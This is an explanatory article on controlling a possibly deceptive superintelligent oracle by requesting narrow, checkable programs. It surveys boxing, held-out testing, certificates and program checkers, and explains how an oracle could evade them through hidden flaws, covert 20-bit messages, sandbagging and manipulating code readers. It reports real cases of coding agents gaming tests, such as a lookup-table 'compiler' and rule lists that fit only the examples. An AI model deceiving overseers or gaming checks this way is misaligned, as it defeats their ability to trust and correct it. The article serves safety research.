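# Asking a superintelligent AI for narrow, checkable programs instead of direct answers

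## What the proposal is and where it came from

In AI safety research, an oracle is an AI that affects the world only through the text or code it returns in reply to questions or requests. It controls no machinery and has no internet access. Its overseers are the people who submit the requests and decide whether to use what it returns.

One proposal for getting useful work out of an oracle that may be dishonest is to ask it for programs that produce answers, instead of asking for the answers directly. For instance, the overseers would request a chess engine instead of a good chess move. They would then test the program, read it and try to verify it before relying on anything it computes. Tor Økland Barstad worked the idea out in 2022 in a series of posts on LessWrong, an online forum where people have long discussed AI risk.

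Barstad was considering a situation in which people have built a superintelligent AI, one far more capable than any human, before learning how to align it, or make its goals match theirs. The AI may only be pretending to share their goals, and it would be very good at predicting what its overseers hope to see. If they asked it for the source code of an aligned AI, written to be as easy as possible to verify, the reply would look helpful whether or not the AI meant well, and they would have no easy way to tell the difference. An AI that only wants to look helpful has a reason to be right only where people can check its work.

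### Oracles and their dangers

The idea of an AI that only answers questions is much older than Barstad's posts. LessWrong's reference entry *Oracle AI* credits the name to the philosopher Nick Bostrom. Stuart Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Bostrom examined the idea at length in *Thinking Inside the Box* (2012). They reviewed methods of controlling such a system and concluded that an oracle might be safer than an unrestricted AI but is still potentially dangerous.

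*Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI*, a shorter companion paper, explains the appeal of an oracle by comparing it with an AI that acts on its own. Libertarians, communists, Kantians and religious groups would each want to build different values into an autonomous AI, but they could all agree that a safe oracle is one that stays in its box and answers accurately. That requirement takes much less description than human values do, so an oracle should be easier to build. The argument isn't meant too literally, and it leaves a hard problem unsolved, because the overseers of a superintelligent oracle cannot confirm for themselves that its answers are accurate.

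The same paper puts the danger of persuasion first. As evidence, it cites role-playing experiments in which Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, played an AI locked in a box and another person played the gatekeeper. The gatekeeper stood to gain ten dollars by refusing to let the AI out, but in three of five attempts Yudkowsky won his release using only argument. Five games for small stakes prove little about how often people would give in when the danger was real. But they make it hard to maintain that a text channel is harmless, since a human managed this and the paper compares the oracle to a committee of extremely clever and convincing people working at high speed. The oracle could also do damage without arguing for its release. It could provide a brilliant piece of technology with an undetectable flaw, or become so important to the economy that nobody would dare switch it off.

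Yudkowsky raised a more basic objection in the essay *Dreams of Friendliness*, as summarised on LessWrong. He argued that an intelligent system holds a few correct beliefs out of a vast number of possible ones, so some process in it must select for correctness, and a process that selects for a result is in effect pursuing a goal. More computing power would serve that goal, so an oracle might conclude that it could answer a question more reliably if it first turned all the matter outside its box into computers, which would kill everyone. The argument is informal, and the step from selecting correct beliefs to seeking resources is doubtful, since a pocket calculator also produces correct results without seeking resources. But Barstad's proposal could work even if the objection is right, because it already assumes that the AI may have goals of its own.

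The proposal does dispute a conclusion that others drew from this. Luke Muehlhauser published a taxonomy of oracles, based on an old draft by Daniel Dewey, in which an oracle with goals can be safe only if those goals are fully compatible with human ones. Anyone who could guarantee that could build a friendly AI instead. If this is right, a misaligned oracle is useless. Barstad is betting that overseers can still get something valuable from one if they are very selective about what kind of thing they request.

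Earlier writers had proposed ways to handle an oracle they distrusted. Overseers could limit it to answering "yes", "no" or "undetermined", which slows any attempt at manipulation. They could reset it after every question so that it cannot carry long plans forward, or put the same question to several differently built oracles, which would all have to tell the same lie to deceive them. *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI* also recommends checking a random sample of answers, drawn only after the oracle has replied, so that it cannot behave well only when tested. This check requires questions that people could have solved themselves given enough time, but a superintelligent oracle is mainly of interest for questions they could not. Barstad's posts include both resets and comparisons, and add the idea of asking for narrow, checkable programs instead of direct answers.

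### A box that takes only precise questions

Asking a powerful solver for a program instead of an answer also has a precedent on the forum. The post *Asking Precise Questions* imagines a box as clever as a million Einsteins cooperating for a century on each question, but which can only handle precisely specified problems. A person supplies a scoring program *f*, and the box returns the input *x* with the highest *f*(*x*) it can find. The person can't ask it to analyse the result of an experiment, but can ask for the values of ten parameters that best explain the data, or for a short program that predicts the data. Likewise, "a program that plays Go well" is too vague, but a program that beats one particular Go-playing AI, even after giving it a nine-stone head start, is precise enough.

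The post asks what people could achieve with such a box, first with one question and then with unlimited questions. Its author doubted that one question would solve any real problem facing humanity, but was more hopeful about unlimited questions, because early answers might help people state later, more complex questions precisely.

Readers of *Asking Precise Questions* soon found problems with requests for programs. One wanted a small, fast algorithm that finds short formal proofs (proofs written so that a machine can check every step) of important theorems. Another replied that this would at best yield a weaker copy of the box, and that its proofs might be incomprehensible. The second worry had a precedent. Automated provers did much of the work on the first proof of the Robbins conjecture, a problem in algebra, and about two years passed before someone understood the result well enough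 to present a version that made sense to people. A further comment was that the *shortest* program that settles a hard mathematical question within a time limit might simply print the finished proof without doing any mathematics.

The last of these comments is important for what came later. A program that only prints a stored answer is equivalent to a direct answer, so the overseers gain nothing by asking for a program. A score that rewards only shortness and speed is therefore not enough. The overseers also need a program that people can read and that works out its answers by a general method.

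*Asking Precise Questions* and Barstad's proposal also ask for programs for different reasons. The post asks for them because people cannot say exactly what they want, and beating a given Go program replaces a vague wish with a goal they can measure with a number. Barstad assumes that the AI understands the wish perfectly well, and asks for a program to make cheating harder.

### Barstad's narrow programs

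In the series *AGI-assisted Alignment*, Barstad asks whether people could start with an unaligned superintelligent AGI and end up with an aligned one, and answers "maybe". (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI with broad abilities rather than skill at one task.) The posts are dated June, July and December 2022 in LessWrong's *AI-Assisted Alignment* index. The first two are written as a conversation between Barstad and a sceptical imaginary friend, who raises many of the best objections.

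The proposal starts from the observation that some requests are easier than others for an oracle to appear to fulfil without actually doing so. A proof of a mathematical conjecture is very hard to fake, while advice on how to run a country would be much easier. Barstad's strategy is to stick to requests whose answers are hard to fake wherever possible, and to look for ways to make the answers to other requests harder to fake.

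Barstad's worked example is chess, where the overseers want good moves. They could describe a position and ask the oracle for the best move and an explanation, but then they would be reading an argument written by something much cleverer than they are. Or they could ask for a program that searches for good moves and run it themselves on any position. Barstad gives several reasons why asking for a program might leave less room for deceit. One is that the oracle can no longer tailor its reply to the one position the overseers care about.

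Barstad calls the program in this example an STV, for "Specialized Transparent Verifiable Program"; a plainer name is "narrow program". Barstad admits that the concept is blurry, as "AI" is, but each of the three adjectives has a definite enough meaning.

A *specialised* program handles a narrow range of tasks. It might do only one type of task and accept input from only one domain, in a fixed format. Some of these programs would work without anything resembling reasoning. If a task does require reasoning, the part of the program that does it should be as limited and as easy to inspect as possible, and isolated from the rest of the program.

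*Transparent* means that people can easily understand how the program works. Barstad qualifies this by saying that the program should be no harder to understand than necessary, even if it isn't easy in an absolute sense. The code should be modular, easy for humans to understand and hard to misunderstand. It should come with diagrams, plain-language descriptions and interactive overviews. A narrow program may contain a neural network, which works through learned numbers that people can't simply read. In that case, the design should restrict what the network does and how much it can influence the rest of the program.

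*Verifiable* means that people can check the program's behaviour. Ideally, a formal proof would show that the whole program does what it should. Failing that, proofs might cover single subroutines or show that the program comes within some margin of a desired property. People can also verify the program by testing individual modules, or by running the complete program on real-world data that the oracle did not have when it wrote the code.

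All of these are matters of degree, so there is no line between programs that qualify and programs that don't. Barstad accepts that overseers may sometimes be only 90 per cent confident that a program works. Whether they should use it then depends on where it would be used. They could still make it one component of a larger system in which it can help if it works and has little opportunity to do damage if it fails.

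The imaginary friend objects that confirming a program plays chess well does not solve alignment, and that the real world is messier than a board game, which makes both verification and proof much harder. Barstad agrees, saying that the example is deliberately simplistic and that he has yet to discuss how far the approach reaches. The chess example therefore illustrates the method but is not evidence that it works for the tasks people would most want a superintelligence to do.

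### Assumptions and purpose

The proposal needs the AI to be confined, which Barstad mostly assumes rather than argues for. The friend points out that a superintelligence might exploit a flaw in the operating system or emit radio signals through its computations. It might also have hidden its abilities so well that nobody thought to confine it. Barstad concedes every point and asks to set them aside. Even a confined AI can still communicate with its overseers through the code it gives them. Barstad suggests limiting how much it can express, for example by letting it flag a suspicious stretch of code and supply an input that triggers the fault, without any written explanation. The friend replies that the input can itself be text.

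Barstad also assumes that the AI can do what the overseers ask, and do it readably. Part of the method depends on this assumption, because overseers who know that the AI could have written clear code have grounds for suspicion when the code is unclear. Otherwise, the code may be unclear only because the task was difficult.

For the proposal to work, the AI must also want to appear helpful or to get a high score from the person or system that rates its replies. Either motive gives it a reason to pass every check the overseers can carry out. An AI with neither motive might refuse to answer or return rubbish.

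Barstad thinks the best outcome is for the first superintelligence to be robustly aligned from the start, and does not offer the proposal as a replacement for solving alignment. *AGI-assisted Alignment* gives two reasons for exploring such strategies as well. The first is that superintelligent AGI might arrive before anyone has solved alignment. The second is that people who believe they have an aligned AI might be mistaken, and could use these methods as an extra check. Barstad compares the proposal to research on geoengineering by someone who also wants to cut carbon emissions now. The longer-term hope is that programs that have passed their checks could help people check more ambitious ones, and eventually an aligned AI.

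The posts drew little attention. LessWrong's index shows them with 10 to 15 points, a measure of readers' votes, while the most popular post on the same page has 339. Barstad thought the ideas were under-discussed but acknowledged that they might have less merit than they seemed to. Barstad also made modest claims for them, offering an outline rather than a watertight argument. The hope was that people who followed it faithfully could bring the total risk to "way less than 50%", though Barstad gave no calculation for that figure.

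## Why a program may leave less room to mislead than an answer

Barstad's stronger reasons for preferring a chess engine to a chess move would hold for almost any program, while the weaker ones depend on the oracle choosing to write a clear program.

### The reasons, applied to chess

Suppose the overseers care about one position. If they ask the oracle for a move there, it can pick the bad move that is easiest to defend and argue persuasively for it. If they ask for an engine, the oracle has to commit to a general way of choosing moves, which will also operate in thousands of positions where the oracle has nothing to gain. The oracle could weaken the engine everywhere, but then the engine would lose games. It could instead add code that takes effect only in certain positions, but then it would have to guess which positions will matter and get the addition past the people who inspect the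 code.

Barstad's second reason is that this guess is difficult. A request for an engine reveals only that someone wants to play chess, and the overseers can enter the position later on their own computer. A direct request gives the question away, and mathematicians have studied how hard that is to avoid. In *On Hiding Information from an Oracle*, Abadi, Feigenbaum and Kilian imagine a person who cannot compute *f*(*x*) herself and must get it from a more powerful party without revealing *x*. She can do this for some functions. For example, to find the exponent *e* for which *g*<sup>*e*</sup> equals *x* in modular arithmetic, she multiplies *x* by *g*<sup>*r*</sup> for a random *r*, sends the product, and subtracts *r* from the reply. But *Encrypted Queries to Multiple Oracles* (1990) describes their main result as negative. If *f* is NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as a large family of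 problems with no known quick solution, she cannot prevent a single powerful party from learning more than the size of *x*, unless a standard assumption in complexity theory is false.

A program avoids this because nobody has to send the question. But the overseers must be able to run the program, whereas the person in the theory had no way to compute *f*. Indirect requests therefore suit tasks where the hard part is finding a method, and are much less useful when the method is well known but the computation is too large.

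Commenters in the LessWrong discussion *Safe questions to ask an Oracle?* proposed the simpler approach of mixing in questions whose answers people already know. If the oracle can't tell these tests from real requests, it risks being caught whenever it lies. But a superintelligence might well notice which questions people could have answered without it.

The third reason is that code can be easier to understand than its outputs. The case for a chess move lies in a huge tree of replies and counter-replies, but a programmer who isn't a strong player can still follow the parts of a simple engine that list the legal moves and search ahead. The part that scores the resulting positions is harder to follow. In *Sable 1.6*, Dylan Hogarth (2026) reported building an engine in about a week with code written by Anthropic's Claude, and put its rating at about 3200, well above any human player's. It scores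 positions with a neural network, so nobody can read off why it prefers one position to another. But Hogarth trained that network from nothing on a home computer, using games the engine played against itself. Overseers could likewise have the oracle write readable training code and run it themselves, so that the oracle never hands over the unreadable learned numbers.

In *Code World Models for General Game Playing*, Murphy (2025) gave the AI an even smaller part of the job. A language model turned the rules of a game into code that lists the legal moves, updates the position and recognises the end of the game. A standard search algorithm, rather than the model, then used this code to choose moves. Anyone who knows the rules can compare the model's code with the rulebook.

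Barstad's fourth reason is that narrow code is easier to prove things about, because it accepts fewer kinds of input. The overseers might ask for a formal proof that the engine always returns a legal move before its time runs out, but they could not expect a proof that the move is always the best one. Fifth, they can test an engine on as many positions as they like. Barstad suggests checking whether it beats other engines while using less computation, which rules out winning just by searching for longer.

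Asking current models for a program instead of direct moves doesn't necessarily make them play worse. In *When a Verified World Model Still Loses* (2026), a model's code for the rules of Connect Four, combined with a search algorithm, won 29 games to 1 against the same model choosing moves directly. But as the title suggests, code that predicts a game's rules perfectly may still not be good enough to win with. Programs also had an advantage in real-time video games in *Think Offline, Act in Real Time* (2026), where a model that wrote, tested and revised a program did better than direct control in every category of game within a few attempts. These results measure skill, so they aren't evidence about how a deceptive model would behave.

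### Answers that people can check directly

These reasons matter little if the overseers can check the answer itself. If they ask the oracle for the prime factors of a 300-digit number, a laptop can multiply the factors almost instantly and soon confirm that each is prime. A number has only one set of prime factors, so the oracle also cannot choose between correct answers, and its motives make no difference.

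Computer scientists have extended this idea to problems where the answer alone isn't so easy to check. In *Certifying Algorithms*, McConnell, Mehlhorn and colleagues (2010) surveyed programs that return a certificate with each answer, which is extra output that lets a simple checker confirm the answer. One example is deciding whether the points of a network can be coloured red and green so that every link joins a red point to a green one. An ordinary program replies only yes or no. A certifying program also supplies the colouring if it replies "yes", or a closed loop with an odd number of links if it replies "no". Colours must alternate around a loop, so an odd number of links would force some point to be both red and green. The user can see that this loop rules out a colouring without knowing why every uncolourable network contains one.

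In 1991, LEDA, a widely used software library, gained a program that decides whether a network can be drawn on paper without crossing lines. The algorithm was known to be correct, but in 1993 a researcher sent in a network that the program had declared impossible to draw without crossings, together with a drawing that had none. The developers took some days to find the mistake in their code. They concluded that programs should justify their answers with certificates that users can easily check.

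A certificate protects the user of an untrusted oracle however the oracle reached its answer. McConnell and colleagues stress that the method may be far beyond the user's competence. They knew of more than a hundred certifying algorithms, covering most of the problems in an introductory course. They also proved that every deterministic program can be made certifying in a weak sense, but the construction is artificial and requires a proof that the program is correct. Where a natural certificate exists, it is enough to ask directly for the answer and its certificate. Asking for the program instead might let the overseers consult the oracle less often, but it would not make any single answer more trustworthy.

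A certificate shows that an answer is correct, but there may be many correct answers. If a network has 20 unconnected pieces, choosing whether to swap red and green in each one gives 2<sup>20</sup> valid colourings, or about a million. The oracle could use its choice among them to send a 20-bit message. Overseers can remove this freedom by fixing a rule in advance, such as colouring the lowest-numbered point in each piece red.

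A different approach is to check ordinary programs that supply no certificates. Blum and Kannan (1995), in *Designing Programs that Check Their Work*, developed the theory of program checkers. A checker receives a program and one input, and may run the program on other inputs before it passes the program or reports a fault. If the program is right on every input, the checker almost certainly passes it. If the program is wrong on the given input, the checker almost certainly reports a fault. If the program is right on that input but wrong on some other, the checker may do either. *Efficient checkers for number-theoretic computations* (1996) applies this theory to arithmetic, with the checker running every time the program does.

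A checker can test one of a program's answers against its others, which is impossible with a lone answer. Suppose a program returns 408 for 17 × 24. The checker can split 24 at random into 9 and 15, run the program on 17 × 9 and 17 × 15, and see whether the results add up to 408. A program that gets one product wrong will usually fail this test. A program that doubled every product would pass, so a real checker needs other comparisons too.

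### A chess move

Those other answers matter in chess. A few moves have short checks, such as a forced checkmate in two, but most good moves have none that anyone knows of. The number of possible moves doesn't fully explain this, since nim, a game of taking objects from piles, can have more and still has a very easy winning strategy (Fraenkel, 2006). Better evidence that short checks are lacking comes from a theorem that Fraenkel and Lichtenstein proved in 1981, which *A Note on the Computational Complexity of Selfmate and Reflexmate Chess Problems* (2022) recounts. On boards of unlimited size, deciding whether White can force a win is EXPTIME-complete, which places it among the hardest problems that computers can solve in exponential time. If every forced win had a short proof that people could check quickly, two classes of problem that most researchers believe to be different would be the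 same. Strictly, the theorem does not apply to the ordinary board, which has a fixed size.

Babai, Fortnow and Lund proved in *Non-Deterministic Exponential Time Has Two-Prover Interactive Protocols* that every EXPTIME-complete problem, including chess on large boards, has a program checker. Their method builds on a protocol in which one false answer forces further false answers about ever simpler claims, until the checker reaches a claim it can verify directly. So although a lone verdict about chess on large boards probably has no short check, a program's verdict can be checked quickly through a randomised series of further queries to the program.

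This is close to a mathematical version of Barstad's first reason, because the advantage comes from the program being fixed in advance. An oracle that answers directly can adapt each answer to the questions it has already heard. A quick cross-examination of such an oracle can settle only the problems in a class called PSPACE, which probably does not include chess on large boards. A fixed program has to give the same answer to a question whatever the checker asked before. Babai and colleagues describe another way to get this benefit, using two respondents who cannot communicate. The questioner puts every question to the first and repeats one of them, chosen at random, to the second. Overseers could try something similar with two isolated copies of the oracle and no program, so the benefit comes more from committing the oracle to its answers than from having it write code.

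The theorem assumes a perfect program, and the checker may reject an engine that makes a mistake in any position. Real chess engines make mistakes, so people judge them by having them play games. A post on the Lifeboat Foundation site describes an experiment in which someone gave two AI coding agents deliberately non-technical instructions to write chess engines from scratch, then planned to rate the results against engines of similar strength. The person didn't have to judge any particular move. But a rating measures an engine's average play, and a strong engine can still choose a bad move in the one position the overseers care about.

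*Computationally Sound Proofs* (2000) complicates this argument by showing that, under certain assumptions, every computation has a short certificate of its correctness. An oracle could therefore certify that a given engine, run for a month on a given position, would choose a given move. The overseers would not have to run the engine themselves, but they would still need a reason to trust it. The certificates are also safe only if false ones are too hard to find, which may not be true for a superintelligence.

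### A forecast of a unique event

No one can check a forecast of a single event, such as whether a particular government will fall next year, until it is too late for the forecast to be useful. But if the oracle supplies a forecasting program, the overseers can run it on the information available before earlier crises and compare its output with what happened. The oracle must not have known those outcomes, or the program might contain them.

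Overseers could instead judge the oracle on its own record. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, proposed rewarding an oracle according to how close its forecast comes to the eventual outcome. If the reward is minus the squared error, for example, the oracle gets the highest average reward by reporting what it actually expects. This works if the oracle wants the reward. An oracle with other aims could forecast accurately ninety-nine times and then lie when the forecast mattered. A program would switch to false forecasts in this way only if the oracle had already written that behavior into its code.

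Forecasts can also change what they predict. Armstrong and O'Rourke simulated an oracle forecasting the profits of 26 fictional companies, where investors reacted to any forecast they saw. A company's profit became 70 per cent of what it would otherwise have been plus 60 per cent of the forecast, so a company that would have made 6 made 7.8 after a forecast of 6. They thought the worst questions to ask an oracle whose answers people read were those where it could make an unlikely outcome likely by predicting it. A program's forecasts can also change what happens, but an oracle that wrote the program without knowing which event it would be used on has less control over which forecast people see.

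The value of the program's record depends on how closely the past cases resemble the new one. Success with fifty ordinary elections is weak evidence about the first election after a revolution. Overseers who can't check whether a new forecast is right can at least investigate the program's record, but they still have to judge the resemblance for themselves.

### A program is a wider channel

The main argument against indirect requests is that a program gives the oracle far more room to influence the world than a short answer does. Armstrong and O'Rourke also proposed a low-bandwidth oracle, which can only choose from a list of answers that people believe to be safe. A yes or no carries one bit of information, a chess move chosen from 32 legal ones carries five, and an engine with 50 kilobytes of source code carries up to 400,000. By this measure, someone who fears manipulation and needs only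 one move should ask for the move without an explanation. The program looks better in Barstad's comparison partly because the direct request also asks for the oracle's arguments.

A program also acts every time it runs, and it can respond to information that the oracle never had. Armstrong and O'Rourke warn that answers which are safe individually may be dangerous in combination. In their example, an overseer trusts messages of up to five bits but wants a ten-bit answer, so the overseer asks two oracles for half each. A program that runs ten thousand times produces ten thousand outputs, and a single oracle could have planned them all together.

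The reply is that the overseers decide where all this information goes. They can run the engine on a computer with no network connection and use a simple separate program to discard any output that isn't a legal move. Each run then releases only about five bits, however long the code is. They can also choose who reads the code, and remove its comments and variable names first so that people see less of the oracle's prose.

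This reply works well for chess, but reading the code, which is one of the main checks on the program, also gives the oracle a way to influence its readers. A commenter on Barstad's first post pointed out that if a person checks the output, the oracle could include something that harms the reader, and if a program checks it, the oracle could exploit a flaw in that program. Removing helpful names and comments makes it harder for the oracle to persuade readers, but it also makes the code harder to understand. The restriction on output gives less protection as the task becomes more ambitious. A legal chess move can do little harm, but a program that designs medicines or factories has to produce long outputs that people then act on.

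The case for asking for a program is strongest when its outputs are short and limited in what they can do, when people can test it on many cases, and when they would have no way to check a direct answer. Chess meets all three conditions unusually well.

### Whether poor code would be suspicious

Several of Barstad's reasons depend on the oracle writing clear code, and its only incentive to do so is the risk that unclear code will look suspicious. Barstad likewise argues that the narrower the program, the more suspicious the overseers should be if the oracle can't prove that it works.

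A reader of the first post doubted that the oracle's output would look helpful, given how far people are from solving alignment. Barstad replied that training would tend to correct visibly poor work, since people would keep adjusting a system whose code had obvious room for improvement. But Barstad conceded that a system could pretend to be less capable than it is, perhaps only at certain kinds of task, though it would have an incentive not to underperform so much that people noticed.

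That concession weakens the argument considerably, because the overseers have to know what the oracle could have done. In chess, they can compare the oracle's engine with existing ones, but they have no similar way to judge how clear its code could have been. Code can also be obscure without any intent to mislead. Hogarth's engine, for example, uses a network that nobody can read because such networks play well. An oracle could therefore make its code somewhat less clear than necessary and blame the difficulty of the task.

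A recent case shows how hard this is to judge. Clauday's *Frontier Coding Agents Now Implement AlphaZero in Three Hours* summarises a 2026 study in which coding agents built programs to play Connect Four. The best agent's program, moving first, beat a perfect solver in seven of eight trials. Another agent, GPT-5.4, consistently used much less of its time allowance, about 0.92 hours against 1.89 to 2.73 for the variants in the comparison. Clauday suggests that it may have recognised the test or held back on purpose. It may also just have stopped early, and we can't tell which from the times alone. Observers couldn't have relied on past performance either, because no agent could do the task in January 2026 and the best could nearly master it three months later.

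The overseers also cannot rely on poor code to reveal bad intent, because a deceptive oracle that wants to look helpful would avoid writing code that looks suspicious. They should expect clear code from both an honest oracle and a competent dishonest one, so clear code is no evidence of honesty. Refusing to use unclear code is still a sensible policy, because it pushes both kinds of oracle towards programs that people can inspect. The overseers then have to inspect those programs.

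## Testing the program on cases with known answers

The simplest way to inspect a program is to run it on questions whose answers people already know. But a dishonest oracle that has seen the questions could simply store the answers in the program. In held-out testing, the overseers keep a set of cases hidden from the oracle and run the program on them only after the oracle has handed it over. A program that only contains stored answers will probably fail, because the oracle did not know which answers to store.

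Chess has an unusually good supply of cases with known answers, since computers have worked out perfect play for every position with seven or fewer pieces. The oracle may have these answers too, but the full tables take up many terabytes, so they can't fit in an engine of ordinary size. For other tasks, the safest cases are ones created after the oracle has written the program, such as numbers the overseers draw at random or the results of new experiments. Older data that people believe to be secret makes a weaker test, because a superintelligence might have reconstructed it from other sources.

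### What a run of correct answers proves

Suppose the program is wrong on a fraction *e* of its possible inputs, and the overseers draw each test at random from all possible inputs. The program passes one test with probability 1 − *e* and *k* independent tests with probability (1 − *e*)<sup>*k*</sup>. If it is wrong on 1 per cent of inputs, it passes 500 tests with probability 0.99<sup>500</sup>, or about 0.7 per cent. In general, a program with an error rate of 3/*k* passes all *k* tests about 5 per cent of the time, so 500 correct answers are good evidence that the error rate is below 0.6 per cent.

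This calculation does not depend on how the program works or how clever its author is, which is true of few other checks on an oracle. A program with a 1 per cent error rate is no more likely to pass 500 random tests if a superintelligence wrote it than if a careless student did, provided the superintelligence can't predict which cases will be drawn.

The same formula shows that random testing can easily miss rare faults. If the program is wrong on one input in a billion, a million random tests will find a fault with probability 1 − (1 − 10<sup>−9</sup>)<sup>1,000,000</sup>, or about 0.1 per cent. The overseers would need almost 700 million tests for an even chance of finding one.

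Engineers had already faced this problem with safety-critical software. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli used the formula to examine whether testing could show that software was safe enough to control an aircraft or a nuclear reactor. Their target was a one-in-a-billion chance of failure during a ten-hour mission. A program that just meets this target would run for more than a million years, on average, before its first failure. Testing 10,000 copies at once would cut the average wait to 114 years.

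Fixing bugs doesn't solve the problem, because testing tends to find the bugs that cause the most failures first. In one experiment that Butler and Finelli cite, removing a program's second and third bugs reduced its failure rate from 98 per cent of inputs to 0.26 per cent. Removing the next three only reduced it to 0.08 per cent. Extrapolating this trend, they estimated that the last bug they would have to remove to reach their target would take about 340,000 years to appear.

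Butler and Finelli found an exception that applies to some narrow programs. If people need an answer only once a month, and each test takes a tenth of a second, the expected wait for a first failure at the same level of safety falls to 16 days. The same reasoning applies to an engine that people consult a few times a year. But Butler and Finelli point out that someone also has to determine whether each answer is right, which often takes longer than running the program.

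The formula also holds only if the tests resemble the program's later use. If the overseers test a chess engine on ordinary games and then use it on strange positions, *e* describes the wrong set of inputs. The program must also behave the same way during and after the tests, so the overseers should prevent it from reading the date or remembering earlier runs.

Letting the oracle try again also makes testing less reliable. If the overseers reveal which cases the program failed and ask for a corrected version, those cases are no longer held out. Even with new cases, a faulty program is more likely to pass by luck when the oracle gets many attempts. If it submits a hundred versions, each wrong on 1 per cent of inputs, and each is tested on 500 new cases, there is about a 48 per cent chance that at least one passes them all.

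### Inputs that nobody can check

All of this requires that people can find out the right answers. Barstad calls the inputs for which they can do so safely the *test range*. In later notes, *Tor Okland Barstad's Shortform*, Barstad instead uses "evaluation range" for everything that people could check safely and "test range" for the part that they use for testing.

Overseers can use a simple program to confirm that a number is prime. They can also check many predictions about how people answer questions by asking real people and comparing the answers. But testing a prediction about how people would respond to a superintelligence's argument may be unsafe, because someone would have to read the argument and it might manipulate them. In other cases, such as whether a plan for building molecular machines would do what people intended, the only conclusive test may be to carry out the plan.

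Most questions that people would want a superintelligence to answer lie outside the test range. The formula guarantees nothing there, since a program could be right on every input that people can check and wrong on all the others. Barstad's method therefore relies on the code behaving the same way inside and outside the range.

One reason to trust the program on untested inputs would be that its code is too short to treat them differently from tested ones. Barstad imagines several AIs competing to write a function that calculates the area of a square. The function must be right on every input in the test range, and shorter code scores higher. If the tests cover sides from 1 to 100, the obvious winner multiplies the side by itself, so it is also right for a side of 500. To return a wrong answer for 500, an AI would have to add a condition, and its longer code would lose the contest.

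The shortest program that passes the tests is the right one only if the tests are varied enough to rule out every shorter wrong program. Suppose a program should compute a square's area from its side, but the tests include only sides of 0 and 1. The shortest program would return the side unchanged, because 0 and 1 are their own squares. It would pass every test and be wrong for all other sides. Overseers who don't know the right answers outside the test range may not notice that their tests have failed to rule out such a program.

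Identical code can also fail outside the range by accident. Many programs store whole numbers in 32 bits, which allows values up to 2,147,483,647. Multiplying a square's side by itself then gives the right area for sides up to 46,340 but can give a nonsensical one at 46,341. Littlewood and Strigini, in *Software Reliability and Dependability* (2000), treat such abrupt changes as a basic difference between software and older machinery. A bridge that holds 20 tonnes will normally hold 15, but they write that you usually can't infer from a digital system's failure-free operation in one context that it will work acceptably in a similar one.

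Barstad proposes to test the step by experiment. The overseers would take a task whose answers they can check everywhere and pretend they can check only part of it. They would hold the contest with tests from that part alone, then see whether the winning programs are also right on the rest. By repeating this with many tasks and test ranges, they could learn which scoring rules tend to produce programs that stay correct beyond their tests.

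The experiment would be worth doing and would probably eliminate some bad scoring rules. But every trial uses questions whose answers people can check, so applying the results to questions they can't check is still an extrapolation. A deceptive AI might also recognise which inputs the overseers could check, and behave well on all of them.

### Rules that only fit the examples

Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, tested how current AI models respond when a checker looks only at known cases. They gave models puzzles that described several toy trains, including their cars and whether each train was travelling east or west. The model had to write a logical rule that explained the directions, such as "a train is eastbound if it carries a red car". A checker then applied the rule to the same trains to test whether it gave the right directions.

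Some models returned a list instead of a rule, stating that train 0 is eastbound, train 1 is eastbound, and so on. The checker accepted these lists because every direction was correct. Other answers looked like general rules but named particular cars, saying that a train was eastbound if it carried car 0_1, car 10_1, or any of the many cars listed between them. These answers were also lists, but a hurried reader would find them harder to recognise.

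To tell shortcuts from real rules, Helff and colleagues changed only the names of the trains and cars. If "train0" becomes "t1" but keeps its red car, a rule about red cars still works, while a list that mentions "train0" fails. They counted an answer as a shortcut if it passed with the original names and failed with the new ones.

Each model attempted 1,000 puzzles. GPT-5 gave 4 shortcuts, and the much smaller GPT-5 nano gave 368. GPT-5 mini gave none when set to think briefly, 32 at medium effort and more than 80 at high effort, so some of the extra thinking went into finding ways around the task. Nearly all the shortcuts were on the harder half of the puzzles, which suggests that models resorted to them when they couldn't find a rule.

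Passing the renaming test shows that a rule does not depend on the trains' names, but not that it is the right rule. An answer could describe each eastbound train by all of its features, such as a short red car followed by a long blue one, without naming it. This list would pass the test and still fail on a new train.

The idea is useful beyond trains because it creates new tests from old ones without requiring new answers. In chess, the overseers could turn the board round, swap the colours of all the pieces and change whose turn it is. A sound engine should give the new position the same evaluation as the old one, with the sides reversed. This works even for positions where nobody knows the best move, so it extends testing slightly beyond the known answers. However, an engine that makes the same mistake in both versions would still pass.

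### Passing the visible tests

In *SpecBench*, Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026) studied the same problem in software of realistic size. They gave AI coding agents 30 tasks, ranging from a reader for a common data format, which took about 1,500 lines in their own version, to an operating-system kernel of about 110,000 lines. Each agent received a written description of the requirements and a set of visible tests, which it could run any number of times while improving its code.

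The visible tests covered one feature at a time, while a held-out set covered the same features in combination. For a database, one visible test might check whether the program can join two tables, and another whether it can group results. A held-out test would require both in one query. The written description required these combinations, so a program that met it would pass both sets. Zhao and colleagues measured the difference between the two pass rates. One database passed 100 per cent of the visible tests and 35 per cent of the held-out ones, a gap of 65 percentage points.

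Almost all the agents scored nearly perfectly on the visible tests, but their scores on the held-out tests varied widely. The largest gap between the two scores was 21 points on tasks of under 10,000 lines and 100 points on tasks of over 25,000 lines. The 90th-percentile gap, meaning that nine runs in ten had a smaller one, grew by about 27 points with each tenfold increase in code size. Size explained only about a fifth of the variation, so the trend is a poor predictor for any single program. More capable models had smaller gaps, but even the best still had them.

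In the most striking failure, the agent, OpenAI's Codex, was supposed to write a C compiler, a program that translates C code into machine instructions. It ran the visible test programs through an existing compiler and stored their outputs in a table. Its 2,900-line "compiler" looked up each program it received and printed the stored result. It passed 97 per cent of the visible tests and none of the held-out ones. Earlier in the same run, the agent had written a genuine compiler that passed 53 per cent of the visible tests and 43 per cent of the held-out ones. The search procedure around the agent discarded it because the table scored higher. Overseers could make the same mistake if they asked an oracle for several programs and kept the one that scored best on the visible tests.

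Such blatant tricks were rare. More often, an agent wrote separate code for each feature, and the pieces failed when they had to share information. Zhao and colleagues call any positive gap "reward hacking", which usually means scoring well on a measure without doing the task it stands for. That label is too broad, because a gap can also appear when an agent tries to build the whole system but isn't capable enough. They say that the agents that wrote disconnected database code were not hacking deliberately.

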